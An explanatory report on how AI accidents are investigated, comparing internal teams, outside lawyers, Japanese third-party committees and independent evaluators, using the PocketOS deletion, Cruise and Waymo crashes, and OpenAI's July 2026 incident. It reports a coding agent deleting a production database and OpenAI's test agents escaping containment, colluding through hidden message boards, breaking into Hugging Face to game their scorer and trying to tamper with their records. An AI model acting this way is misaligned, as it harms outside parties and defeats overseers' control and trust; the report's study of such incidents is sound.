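# Investigating AI-related accidents: internal and third-party committees, their powers, and preventing recurrence

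## What an investigation after an AI accident is for

An AI accident investigation examines how an artificial intelligence system came to cause harm and how to prevent the same thing from happening again. Aviation offers the clearest model. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for air accident investigations. Under its *Annex 13* (2024), the sole aim of a state's safety investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability.

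AI has nothing so settled. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, drew lessons from nine safety-critical industries and judged that the investigation and analysis of incidents was still immature in AI. Developers' own staff, lawyers, research organisations, road-safety agencies and state attorneys general all currently investigate AI incidents. They have different aims, and treating their jobs as the same causes a good deal of confusion.

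### Incidents, accidents and near misses

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or failure causes harm or nearly does. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, had a typical one in April 2026. It was using a coding agent (an agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or browser). The agent misread a routine task and deleted the company's entire production database and its backups in nine seconds. This caused a 30-hour outage, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

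An accident is an incident in which unintended harm occurred. Examples are the PocketOS deletion and a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, when a driverless Waymo taxi struck a nine-year-old girl crossing the road near her school. A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not, such as a driverless taxi passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Regulators do act on such driving. The US road-safety regulator opened an evaluation after a Waymo vehicle failed to stop for a school bus in Atlanta, according to School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo driverless vehicles continues following latest collision with student*.

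Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. Wei and Heim include them, but the OECD's *Name it to tame it* requires actual harm and calls an event that could plausibly have led to harm a "hazard". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found the same split across the field in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes "near harm", while the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm already done. Lawmakers have some reason to prefer the narrower definition, since a legal duty needs a clear boundary. The broader one is more useful to investigators, because a near miss can expose the same weakness as an accident with far less harm. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries routinely track near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

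### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It used ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent is given a target program and a specified weakness, which it must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with some safeguards switched off. It intended to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another.

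Containment failed. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and on 8 July some began leaving messages for each other in a shared internal service, as other agents had done in training since May. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later studied the records with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released, and the rest ran on its public model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's interpretation is that the attackers were mainly looking for clues to how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

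OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as an ordinary customer, whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI began an inquiry only on 19 July, after an alert about odd activity inside its network. On 20 July, nine days after the first break-in, it worked out that the intruders were probably its own agents, and it told the public the next day. The agents gained nothing from the break-in because OpenAI's scorer never ran the check they were trying to beat (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

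### Response, investigation, liability, notification

Incident response stops the harm. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories used as message boards. By 25 July the company had halted all training and use of the research model. These steps did not explain the cause, and they did not have to, but a response can succeed and still leave the cause in place. When agents crashed the shared service on 4 July, staff repaired it and testing resumed on 7 July. A day later the agents had a new message board.

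An investigation explains what harm happened, why, and what must change. It is slower than the response to the accident. OpenAI and METR, for example, both published their accounts on 26 August, five weeks after the disclosure. It also conflicts with the response, because responders want to wipe a compromised machine, while investigators want it left untouched.

Assigning liability means deciding who must answer for the harm, which is ultimately up to a court. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, arguing that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. It also wants court-ordered changes, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered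 changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had published both its own report and an independent one, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

The published investigations are already part of a legal defence, and the other side can read them too. Wei and Heim have this difficulty in mind when they write that learning and accountability tend to require opposite designs. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. They suggest building separate systems for the two purposes, roughly as aviation does.

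Some laws require companies to notify a regulator of an accident by a deadline, and Sidhu and colleagues list these deadlines. The EU AI Act gives a provider two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious incidents. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, allows fifteen days for a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Where the duty is clear, the process can be quick. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, about the Santa Monica collision on the day it happened, and the agency had the required written report five days later, according to NHTSA records.

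At a hearing on 10 August, an official of California's emergency office said that the July incident, by contrast, "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had already explained why it might not in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm on the scale of bodily injury, deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a company would often have to investigate before it knew whether it had to report, even though the purpose of reporting is to bring out the facts.

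Later events tended to support them. When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. On 26 August, METR reported that at least 20% of the agents in its records had shown clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts (the records of their runs). In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. This finding probably would not have changed the outcome of the legal test, because the requirement about catastrophe would still have applied. But it came sixteen days after the state had given its answer. Three months later, the state's attorney general was suing over an event that the state's emergency office had not considered reportable.

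### Why AI accidents are hard to investigate

An engineer investigating the failure of a conventional program can often find the faulty line of code. A language model has no such line, because its developers create it by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until it does well in training, and it also picks up whatever habits the training happened to reward. OpenAI had the model, the training records and strong reasons to investigate thoroughly, but it found only a trend. During a training run that fed into the research model, attempts to search for hidden files and probe system settings became more common, and training then reinforced them. OpenAI wrote only that this "may have contributed" to what the model did in July.

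Rerunning the event may not settle the matter either. A model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same instructions can produce a different run, and in July each agent was also reacting to what hundreds of others had just posted. As a sensible safety measure, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so METR could not try a rerun, its most obvious experiment. OpenAI told METR that even its own researchers had no access to the model.

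A single AI system can also involve several companies. At PocketOS, the model came from Anthropic and the coding tool from Cursor. The database was hosted by Railway, a cloud provider whose service let one destructive command wipe the backups as well, as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes. An investigator who talked to only one of these firms would get a partial account, and quite possibly a self-serving one. Sidhu and colleagues note that signs of an incident are scattered among developers, cloud providers and the firms that build on a model, so no single actor sees them all. In the July incident, for example, evidence from OpenAI and Hugging Face had to be combined to show a single event. OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials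 after its own breach, and had found an OpenAI server name during its own inquiry.

An investigation's records can be too long for people to read. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Its three researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, but one overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. Worse, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had slanted its analysis. METR acknowledges this and says that an investigation of this kind would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

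Some findings are better supported than others. The figure of 1,200 agents agrees with a plain text search of the logs, which returned 1,196 transcripts. The account of what the agents were thinking deserves less confidence because it relies much more on AI summaries.

### Who investigates

An internal team consists of the organisation's own staff or a committee it controls. OpenAI reviewed the July incident this way, with help from outside advisers. Its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review, as OpenAI (2026) announced on the day it disclosed the incident. An outside law firm investigates with the organisation as its client, so the work may come under legal privilege. This rule lets a client keep certain communications with its lawyers out of legal proceedings. OpenAI used outside counsel in July, assisted by experts from the security company CrowdStrike.

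A third-party committee is a temporary panel of outsiders that an organisation appoints to investigate the organisation itself. Such committees are well established in Japan, where companies appoint them after accounting and product-quality scandals. An independent evaluator is an outside research body that examines a developer's AI systems by agreement with the developer. METR is one such evaluator, and it saw OpenAI's records because OpenAI gave it access.

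A statutory investigator is a public body that a law empowers to investigate accidents, so it needs no invitation. One example is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which published its first account of the Santa Monica crash on 3 March 2026, as covered in Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. A public inquiry is an investigation that a government sets up into one event or failure of wide public concern, usually led by a judge or another senior figure. It commonly hears witnesses in public and may take years.

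Several of these can apply to one accident. Two federal agencies opened investigations into the Santa Monica collision, one to look for a defect in the vehicle and the other to look for the causes of the crash.

### The steps in order

1. Stop the harm, and save the records before repairs erase them.
2. Decide who will investigate.
3. Agree the terms of reference, the written mandate that sets the questions, the period, the access and the right to publish.
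4. Obtain the evidence, by request or by compulsory power (a legal power to require documents, testimony or entry, backed by penalties).
5. Check that the evidence is complete and that nobody, the AI system included, has altered it.
6. Reconstruct the sequence of events.
7. Identify the contributing causes, meaning the conditions or decisions that made the accident happen, or made it more likely or worse.
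8. Report the findings, choose corrective actions, and check later that they have held.

In practice, investigations return to earlier steps. METR agreed its questions with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. Its first set of about 285 transcripts was too narrow, and OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, the second time with more than a thousand further records. They revised their report substantially after each visit, while OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way.

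## Choosing between an internal team, outside lawyers and a third-party committee

An organisation usually chooses its investigator in the first days after an accident, when it knows least about what happened and has the most to fear from the findings. It can use its own staff, hire a law firm, or appoint a panel of outsiders. Independence is only one consideration, because explaining what the AI system did and judging how the company behaved are different jobs. The staff who can explain the system are often badly placed to judge their employer.

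A robotaxi accident in San Francisco shows the difference. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The car hit her and stopped, but its software had wrongly classified the event as a side-impact collision, so it began to pull over and dragged her 20 feet while she was trapped underneath (Fortune, 2024). Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. The company lost its permit to run driverless cars in California because of what it then told regulators.

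### Internal teams

The best argument for an internal team is speed, because it can start work before an outside firm could be hired. According to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, Cruise staff gathered in a virtual "war room" on the evening of the accident, and managers held a crisis meeting at six the next morning. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials later that day.

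Staff also know the system and have access to it. This matters even more with AI models than with cars, because much of the evidence is in training records and internal tools that outsiders have never seen. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's investigators could search the company's own systems from the first day, while METR's researchers had six days on the premises. An internal inquiry requires little beyond staff time, and it avoids giving outsiders access to unreleased models and unrepaired security holes.

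An internal team's weakness is that its investigators report to the people whose decisions they are examining, and will go on working for them afterwards. Even honest staff may miss problems because they are used to them. In *Third-Party Committees and the De Facto Power of Soft Law*, Fukui (2021) argues that an organisation has a blind spot about its own conduct and cannot judge impartially which of its long-standing practices are inappropriate. OpenAI's staff may have had this blind spot when they treated the crash of 4 July as a mere fault to repair.

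A company does further damage when it presents an internal team's findings as impartial. TOA, a Japanese construction company, investigated its own poor work on the ground beneath a runway at Tokyo International Airport. Its vice-president chaired the investigating committee, and a corporate lawyer was deputy chair. According to Fukui, TOA acknowledged that this was not a third-party committee but announced the results as though they were impartial. A volunteer group that grades such reports unanimously gave TOA's an F.

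### Outside lawyers and legal privilege

Law firms are experienced in questioning witnesses and reviewing documents, and they can assign dozens of people to a case within days. An engineer may also speak more freely to an outside lawyer than to a manager. But law firms are expensive, and few can work out why a model behaved as it did, so they normally hire engineers as well. A more serious problem is that they owe loyalty to the client, who may be more interested in its legal exposure than in an account of the accident.

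Many companies choose lawyers mainly for confidentiality. Under US law, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and work-product protection covers material prepared because of expected litigation. Neither covers the underlying facts, so an AI agent's logs do not become secret just because a lawyer has collected them.

In *Investigating AI Incidents and Misconduct* (2026), the consultancy BRG advises companies to call in counsel before they define an investigation's scope, collect data or write down findings, because an opponent in court may otherwise obtain the results. BRG has an interest in selling investigations, but the worry is reasonable. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, has spent eight years asking companies to share their failures, with disappointing results. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026),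 he attributes much of this to liability. A frank written account of how a product hurt someone could help a plaintiff's case. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar suits waiting on the outcome.

Hiring a lawyer to oversee an investigation does not guarantee that its report will stay confidential. In 2019 the US bank Capital One disclosed that a hacker had taken data on about 106 million people. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a security company, to respond to such incidents. After the breach, the bank's outside law firm signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would do much the same work but report to the lawyers. Customers suing the bank asked for Mandiant's report, and in May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over. A district judge upheld the order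 the following month.

The test was whether Mandiant would have written a substantially similar report even if no one had expected a lawsuit. The magistrate judge concluded that it would have. Capital One had first paid for the work as a business expense, and had given the report to about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountants. The retailer Target, by contrast, had run two inquiries after its own breach, one for the business and one to inform its lawyers. In 2015, a federal judge in Minnesota let Target withhold most of the material from the lawyers' inquiry.

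These rulings discourage companies from sharing findings internally. Showing a report to fifty employees weakens the claim that it exists for litigation, but those are the employees who need to learn from it. A company that listens only to its litigators will therefore show the findings to very few people, or ask for an oral report instead of a written one. McGregor suggests a compromise in which in-house lawyers turn incidents into new engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This would be better than learning nothing, but other companies would not learn from the incident. Even inside the company, an engineer who receives a requirement without an account of the incident behind it may not see why it matters, and could drop it a year later when it gets in the way.

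Target's approach seems best for AI accidents. Engineers write a factual account of the causes, assuming that a court may read it, and lawyers give their advice separately. The company gives up some legal protection but gets a document it can circulate and publish.

### How Cruise divided the work

On 25 October 2023, the day after California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended its permit and accused it of not disclosing that its car had dragged a pedestrian, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what it had told officials. Cruise also hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the root cause of the accident. This was a sensible division, and Quinn Emanuel said that people with engineering expertise should judge the safety of the cars.

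The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. Its report, dated 24 January 2024, strongly criticised its client. Cruise's leaders had known about the dragging before they met regulators on 3 October, and had been fixated on correcting press stories that blamed the Cruise car for the first collision. They planned to play officials a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging. *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024) describes criticism of the company for a failure of leadership and an "us-versus-them" mentality.

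On the most damaging question, Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence to date did not establish that Cruise intended to deceive regulators. This finding had some support, since Cruise had sent the full video to NHTSA within hours of their meeting, and employees said they had discussed the dragging fully with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments.

Still, this finding had the weakest support. Quinn Emanuel had not interviewed any of the regulators, so it relied mainly on company documents and the memories of people with a lot to lose. A forensic review could not determine which video the DMV had seen. Some witnesses were unavailable, partly because Cruise had laid off staff after the suspension, nearly a quarter of its workforce according to *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024). The firm did not consider interviews with these witnesses essential.

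IoT World Today's *Cruise Under DOJ Investigation Following Published Report on Self-Driving Taxi Accident* reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and it accepted a $500,000 fine. Quinn Emanuel may have described its evidence fairly, but readers who took "not established" to mean "did not happen" would have been misled.

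Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, had noticed another gap. Quinn Emanuel represented both Cruise and GM, but it quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length while disclosing nothing about GM's and almost nothing about the companies' communications with each other. Readers therefore cannot tell what GM knew or when, even though Cruise mentioned the dragging in one of its reports to NHTSA only after GM urged it to.

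The report is public, although every page carries a privilege notice. A judge at the utilities commission had ordered Cruise to attach it to a settlement motion, and Cruise released it a few days before the deadline. Exponent's analysis came out with heavy redactions, and Smith complains that they hid even the number of cameras on the car. The public could therefore read what executives had written to one another, but much less of the engineering analysis of why the car moved off with a woman underneath it, which was more useful for preventing another accident.

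### The Japanese third-party committee

Japan has gone further than most countries in trying to take this kind of control away from the client. Its third-party committees, made up mostly of lawyers, establish the facts of a scandal, explain its causes and recommend ways to prevent a recurrence. Gen Goto, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, explains how the custom arose in a post for ECGI, a corporate governance institute. Japanese boards historically had no truly independent directors, so a committee was the only realistic way for a company to show that it could correct its own misconduct. The public welcomed the reports because Japan lacks the discovery process through which US shareholders obtain documents. The custom is now so strong that companies can be criticized merely for delaying the appointment of a committee.

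The Japan Federation of Bar Associations published guidelines for these committees in 2010. The lawyer Tadashi Kunihiro reproduced the main clauses that year in notes for a workshop with Japan's financial regulators, 國廣 (2010), in *第三者委員会と資本市場の規律* ("Third-party committees and the discipline of capital markets"). They cover the points on which Quinn Emanuel's work was most open to criticism:

- **Membership.** Nobody with an interest in the company may sit. A company's regular lawyers count as interested, as the law firm brochure Tanabe & Partners' *企業不祥事における緊急対応策* (2018) explains.
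- **Control of the report.** Only the committee may draft it, and in principle the committee also controls the material it has gathered. It must include findings that hurt the current management.
- **Advance sight.** The company may see no part of the report before the committee submits it.
- **Publication.** The company agrees at the outset to disclose the report to those affected without delay. If it holds anything back, it must give a specific reason, such as privacy, trade secrets or a risk to an official investigation.

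Two more provisions would suit AI accidents well. A committee must look beyond the event for similar cases, weak controls and problems in the company's culture. It may also make "grey" findings, which it couldn't prove in court, as long as it indicates how strong the suspicion is. AI investigators often have only enough evidence for findings of this kind. OpenAI's statement that a trend in training "may have contributed" to the July attack is a grey finding, although it would be more useful if it indicated how likely that was.

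Tenma, a Japanese maker of plastic products, followed these rules closely when it investigated suspected improper payments at an overseas subsidiary. It received its committee's report on 13 March 2020, a little over three months after announcing the problem. According to 天馬's *第三者委員会の調査報告書の公表等に関するお知らせ* (2020), Tenma's notice to investors, the committee itself decided what to remove from the public version. This is much better than letting the company decide. The committee removed the names of staff but not those of directors, and disguised the country involved.

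All this rests on a contract. No statute creates the committees, and they cannot force anyone to talk, although they may record any obstruction in the report. Even so, the guidelines have become normal practice, partly because the Tokyo Stock Exchange refers companies to them, according to *不適切な会計処理に係る第三者委員会への対応について* (2013), a notice from Japan's institute of accountants (JICPA). Fukui argues that companies also tend to carry out the recommendations, even reluctantly, because they cannot survive without the trust of investors and customers.

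#### Who picks and pays the members?

The obvious objection to third-party committees is that the company under investigation chooses and pays them. Fukui accepts that some managers have used committees to protect themselves and hide the causes. Goto reports complaints that committees lack expertise, endorse the company's version of events and sometimes find a scapegoat.

In April 2014 Kunihiro and a group of other lawyers began grading published reports, including the one from TOA. They post the grades online and let those involved publish objections. This remedy is cheap and rather clever, because it puts committee members' professional reputations at risk. Fukui worries that it leads to an infinite regress, since someone could also grade the graders. That seems a less serious drawback than that grading works only on published reports, and only if the graders understand the subject. A panel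 of lawyers could easily miss a weak explanation of why a model misbehaved.

Some critics want to bar committee members from any other work on the case because the hope of later fees might soften their findings. 木目田, 井浪 and colleagues (2025) reply in *第三者委員会、責任調査委員会等の調査委員会の役割・機能*, published in a client newsletter from the law firm Nishimura & Asahi, that lawyers do not distort their work for fees. Even if some did, they argue, it would be worth having members stay on to help carry out their own recommendations. They also complain that a company in trouble may end up paying for crisis lawyers, a third-party committee, a separate committee on directors' liability and another set of lawyers to sue the directors, with staff answering similar questions each time.

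They are right about the waste, and right to concede that a committee which only investigates is easier to shield from management. But their argument is about what members do after the report. The company still selects the members beforehand, and it can avoid people with a record of harsh reports. Some panels are harsh anyway. In April 2026, a group of lawyers investigating corruption at the University of Tokyo wrote that the university's "self-correcting function is seriously lacking", as quoted in Jiji Press' *Panel Blasts Univ. of Tokyo over Corruption Scandals*.

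Strict independence can also make an investigation less accurate and less fair. Fukui says that a committee of only outsiders may struggle to get staff to cooperate, and that including some insiders could allow a deeper investigation. Goto notes that the people a committee accuses may get no chance to refute its findings. The ban on showing the company a draft makes this harder to fix, but a committee can still put each allegation to the person concerned in an interview, without handing over any text. It should do so at least when the allegation is technical, because outsiders make technical mistakes.

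### The Kanazawa Seaside Line accident

After an accident on a driverless railway near Tokyo, a different kind of committee worked on prevention and left a state investigator to determine the cause. On 1 June 2019, a train on the Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the stop at the end of the track. The line used conventional automation, built from circuits and fixed rules, rather than machine learning.

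The Japan Transport Safety Board investigated the cause. A separate accident prevention committee of experts, researchers and companies that ran other driverless railways was formed on 14 June. The Japan Deep Learning Association's *Study Group 'AI governance and its Evaluation' Report on the Session #7* (2021) describes how the committee worked. The safety board and the railway company shared their findings, and the committee confirmed the presumed cause, a broken wire in the circuit that carried the direction signal to the motor controls.

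By 19 July the committee had agreed on the repairs. The company would change the circuits and software so that a train could not depart if the direction signal failed, and so that the emergency brake came on if the automatic stopping system lost power. It would also remove a relay that let trains reverse automatically to correct their stopping position. A railway research institute checked that the measures would work. Automated service resumed on 31 August, three months after the accident, while the safety board was still investigating.

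The other operators were probably the committee's most valuable members. They checked their own systems and confirmed that their trains would not run if a wire broke. The Seaside Line's designers had kept an approach from manned operation, when a driver would presumably have noticed a train about to go the wrong way. Fukui's blind spot fits this case very well, and competitors were needed to show that the problem was avoidable. After a containment failure, AI developers could do the same for each other by testing whether their own evaluation environments have the same vulnerability.

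But the railway had an easier task, because engineers can find a broken wire, show that it produces the fault and design a circuit that fails safely. It is harder to identify what to repair when a model has picked up a tendency in training, and participants in the JDLA session warned that an AI system adjusted too closely to one accident could cause others. They also thought that perhaps only a third-party committee could determine who was responsible in unclear cases, for example if AI systems colluded. Six years later, about 700 of OpenAI's agents did join a common attack, but the outsiders who explained it were model evaluators. A typical Japanese committee of lawyers and accountants would have struggled with the transcripts.

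### Mixed forms and how to choose

Most serious AI accidents call for a combination of internal and outside investigators. Organizations usually start with an internal team and bring in outsiders once the scale of the problem is clear. Kaketsuken, a Japanese maker of blood products, set up an internal committee with one outside lawyer on 1 July 2015, after finding that its manufacturing methods did not match the approved ones. The committee uncovered a long history of disregard for the rules. In September, Kaketsuken announced a new committee made up only of outsiders (*第三者委員会の設置について*, 2015). OpenAI and METR instead worked in parallel, which is faster and lets outsiders ask for evidence before it degrades.

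In either case, the outsiders need to see the original evidence and choose some of it themselves. If they receive only the internal report, they can check its reasoning but will not find what it left out. Their contract has to give them this access, since they have no power to demand it.

An organisation should lean towards outside investigators early on if someone has died or been seriously injured, because victims and their families have little reason to trust the company's account. People outside the company who were harmed in other ways have little reason to trust it either, because they usually cannot see its records. If senior managers may be at fault, nobody who reports to them should lead the inquiry, and they should have no say in who does. A repeat of an earlier accident suggests that the last investigation missed something or that its remedy failed, so the same team would be assessing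 its own work. Doubts about the company's candour are perhaps the strongest reason to use outsiders. By the time the DMV suspended Cruise's permit, an internal report could not have settled what the company had meant to tell regulators.

An internal team is the better choice for most near misses, and for failures that harmed nobody outside the company and seem to have a technical cause. There are too many of these incidents to convene a panel for each one, and a company that tried would soon stop looking for them. A small firm may also gain little from outside investigators. If PocketOS had appointed a committee after a coding agent deleted its database, the committee would have had no more right than PocketOS to see the records of Anthropic, Cursor or Railway.

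| Facts at the start | Who should lead | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss or minor failure, no harm outside the organisation | Internal team | A reviewer from another department, and full records in case the matter grows |
| Lawsuits likely, but no doubt about the company's honesty | Engineers, for the causes | Outside lawyers who advise separately |
| Death, serious injury or serious harm to outsiders | Independent panel, alongside any state investigator | Internal staff to supply records and run tests |
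| Senior managers implicated, or the company's statements in doubt | Third-party committee that the managers concerned did not choose | Independent engineers, and interviews with people outside the company |
| Repeat of an earlier accident | Outsiders who had no part in the earlier inquiry | Specialists from other companies with similar systems |

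## Agreeing the scope, the access and the right to publish

An outside investigator without legal powers has only the rights that the company under investigation agrees to give. The terms of reference record those rights, so the investigator should negotiate them before starting work, while the company still needs someone credible to take the job. An investigator who needs more rights later can only ask the company for them or resign.

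Most agreements need nine clauses, and a company can offer a weak or a strong version of each:

| Clause | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | A fixed list that the company has approved | A list the investigators draft, with a right to add questions as evidence comes in |
| Period | Dates the company chooses | From the first known sign of the problem until it stopped, with a right to move both dates |
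| Systems and data | Files the company selects | A right to search the original records and to run the AI model involved |
| Interviews | Staff the company puts forward | Anyone the investigators name, in private and free to discuss confidential matters |
| Time | A few days, extended if the company wishes | An early date for the basic facts, and a final deadline that depends on when the data arrives |
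| Payment | A fee that the company can withhold | No fee, or one paid in advance, with every other benefit disclosed |
| Redaction | The company may remove any non-public information | The company may remove only listed kinds of information, with a reason for each cut |
| Publication | The company may veto the report | The investigators publish by a set date, whatever they find |
| Limits | The terms themselves are confidential | The report describes the terms, the refusals and any conclusion that rests on hidden evidence |

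Few companies would accept every term in the right-hand column, and an investigator may reasonably accept some weak clauses to start quickly. METR published many of the terms of its 2026 work at OpenAI and Anthropic, and they give a good idea of what an investigator gives up by accepting such clauses.

### What METR asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, METR published the post *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and a misalignment incident is one in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions. METR wanted independent researchers to lead the investigation of the most serious incidents, or at least review it in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause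 investigations*.

METR's questions covered both the behaviour and its causes. On the behaviour, investigators should find out which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people, colluded or would have done something worse in other circumstances. On the causes, they should find out whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably deal with it.

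To answer these questions, the researchers would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or the original test environments, interviews with staff, and permission to have an AI model search the training data for similar episodes. For a deeper investigation, METR suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how it affected the behaviour.

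Each kind of access supports different findings. Transcripts show what an agent did and what reasoning it wrote down, but researchers have to run the model to learn whether it would stop if the instructions were clearer. After some similar accidents, Anthropic was able to rerun its own models, and partly as a result it withdrew its first account of what the models had believed. The best evidence of how a model acquired a habit is usually in the training data and records, which companies are least willing to share.

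METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The next day, it agreed with OpenAI to do a narrow investigation.

### Questions and period

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, the agents' instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question, and the other six closely matched questions in METR's post.

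Everything else was out of scope, as METR makes clear, including:

- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern of incidents
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how OpenAI could correct it
- how well the safeguards worked
- how far the security compromise extended
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate.

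A short list made sense for three people with a few days, and METR was open about the review's limited scope. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* noted beforehand that METR had explicitly distinguished its brief review from a comprehensive root-cause investigation.

However, METR could ask whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour, but not whether OpenAI's training had. It found that the test did contribute. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness, and an agent with an impossible task tends to look for ways to cheat. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on a message board. METR could not follow this promising lead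 because training was out of scope, but a right to add even one or two questions would have allowed it to.

OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It explained that on 26 June a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the internal service that agents used as a message board, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. These dates are sensible for a history of the attack, but they leave out much of what happened before and after it. Jackson and Ford (2026) point out in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and that an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity late that month. Agents also continued to break into OpenAI's own infrastructure until 19 July.

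The dates weakened METR's conclusions too. It could not confirm that a model first gained administrator access on 26 June. It saw no agent successfully alter its records afterwards, but could not rule out that some did after 13 July, when they had broken into more of OpenAI's systems. Neither side is likely to know at the outset when an accident began, so it is better to define the period by the behaviour under investigation than by fixed dates.

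### Data, interviews and time

OpenAI chose the files that METR saw. METR could not search the company's systems itself, but it could ask for more data, and OpenAI provided it several times. OpenAI had assembled the first set of transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. This was a reasonable way to find the attackers, but it was poorly suited to finding out what else the agents were doing. The researchers received a nearly complete set only on their last visit. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research member of the team, wrote that the team's understanding of events and of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" at that point, as Jackson and Ford report.

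An access clause also has to cover the tools for analysis. METR planned to read the transcripts with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's cybersecurity filters interfered until OpenAI let the researchers work without them. OpenAI also raised their rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. If OpenAI had taken a few days to grant either request, the researchers would have lost much of their six-day investigation.

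The biggest gap was that METR could not query the locked research model. A company can keep a dangerous model out of normal use and still let investigators query a sealed copy on an isolated machine. The agreement should require this access before anyone decides to permanently delete or disable the model.

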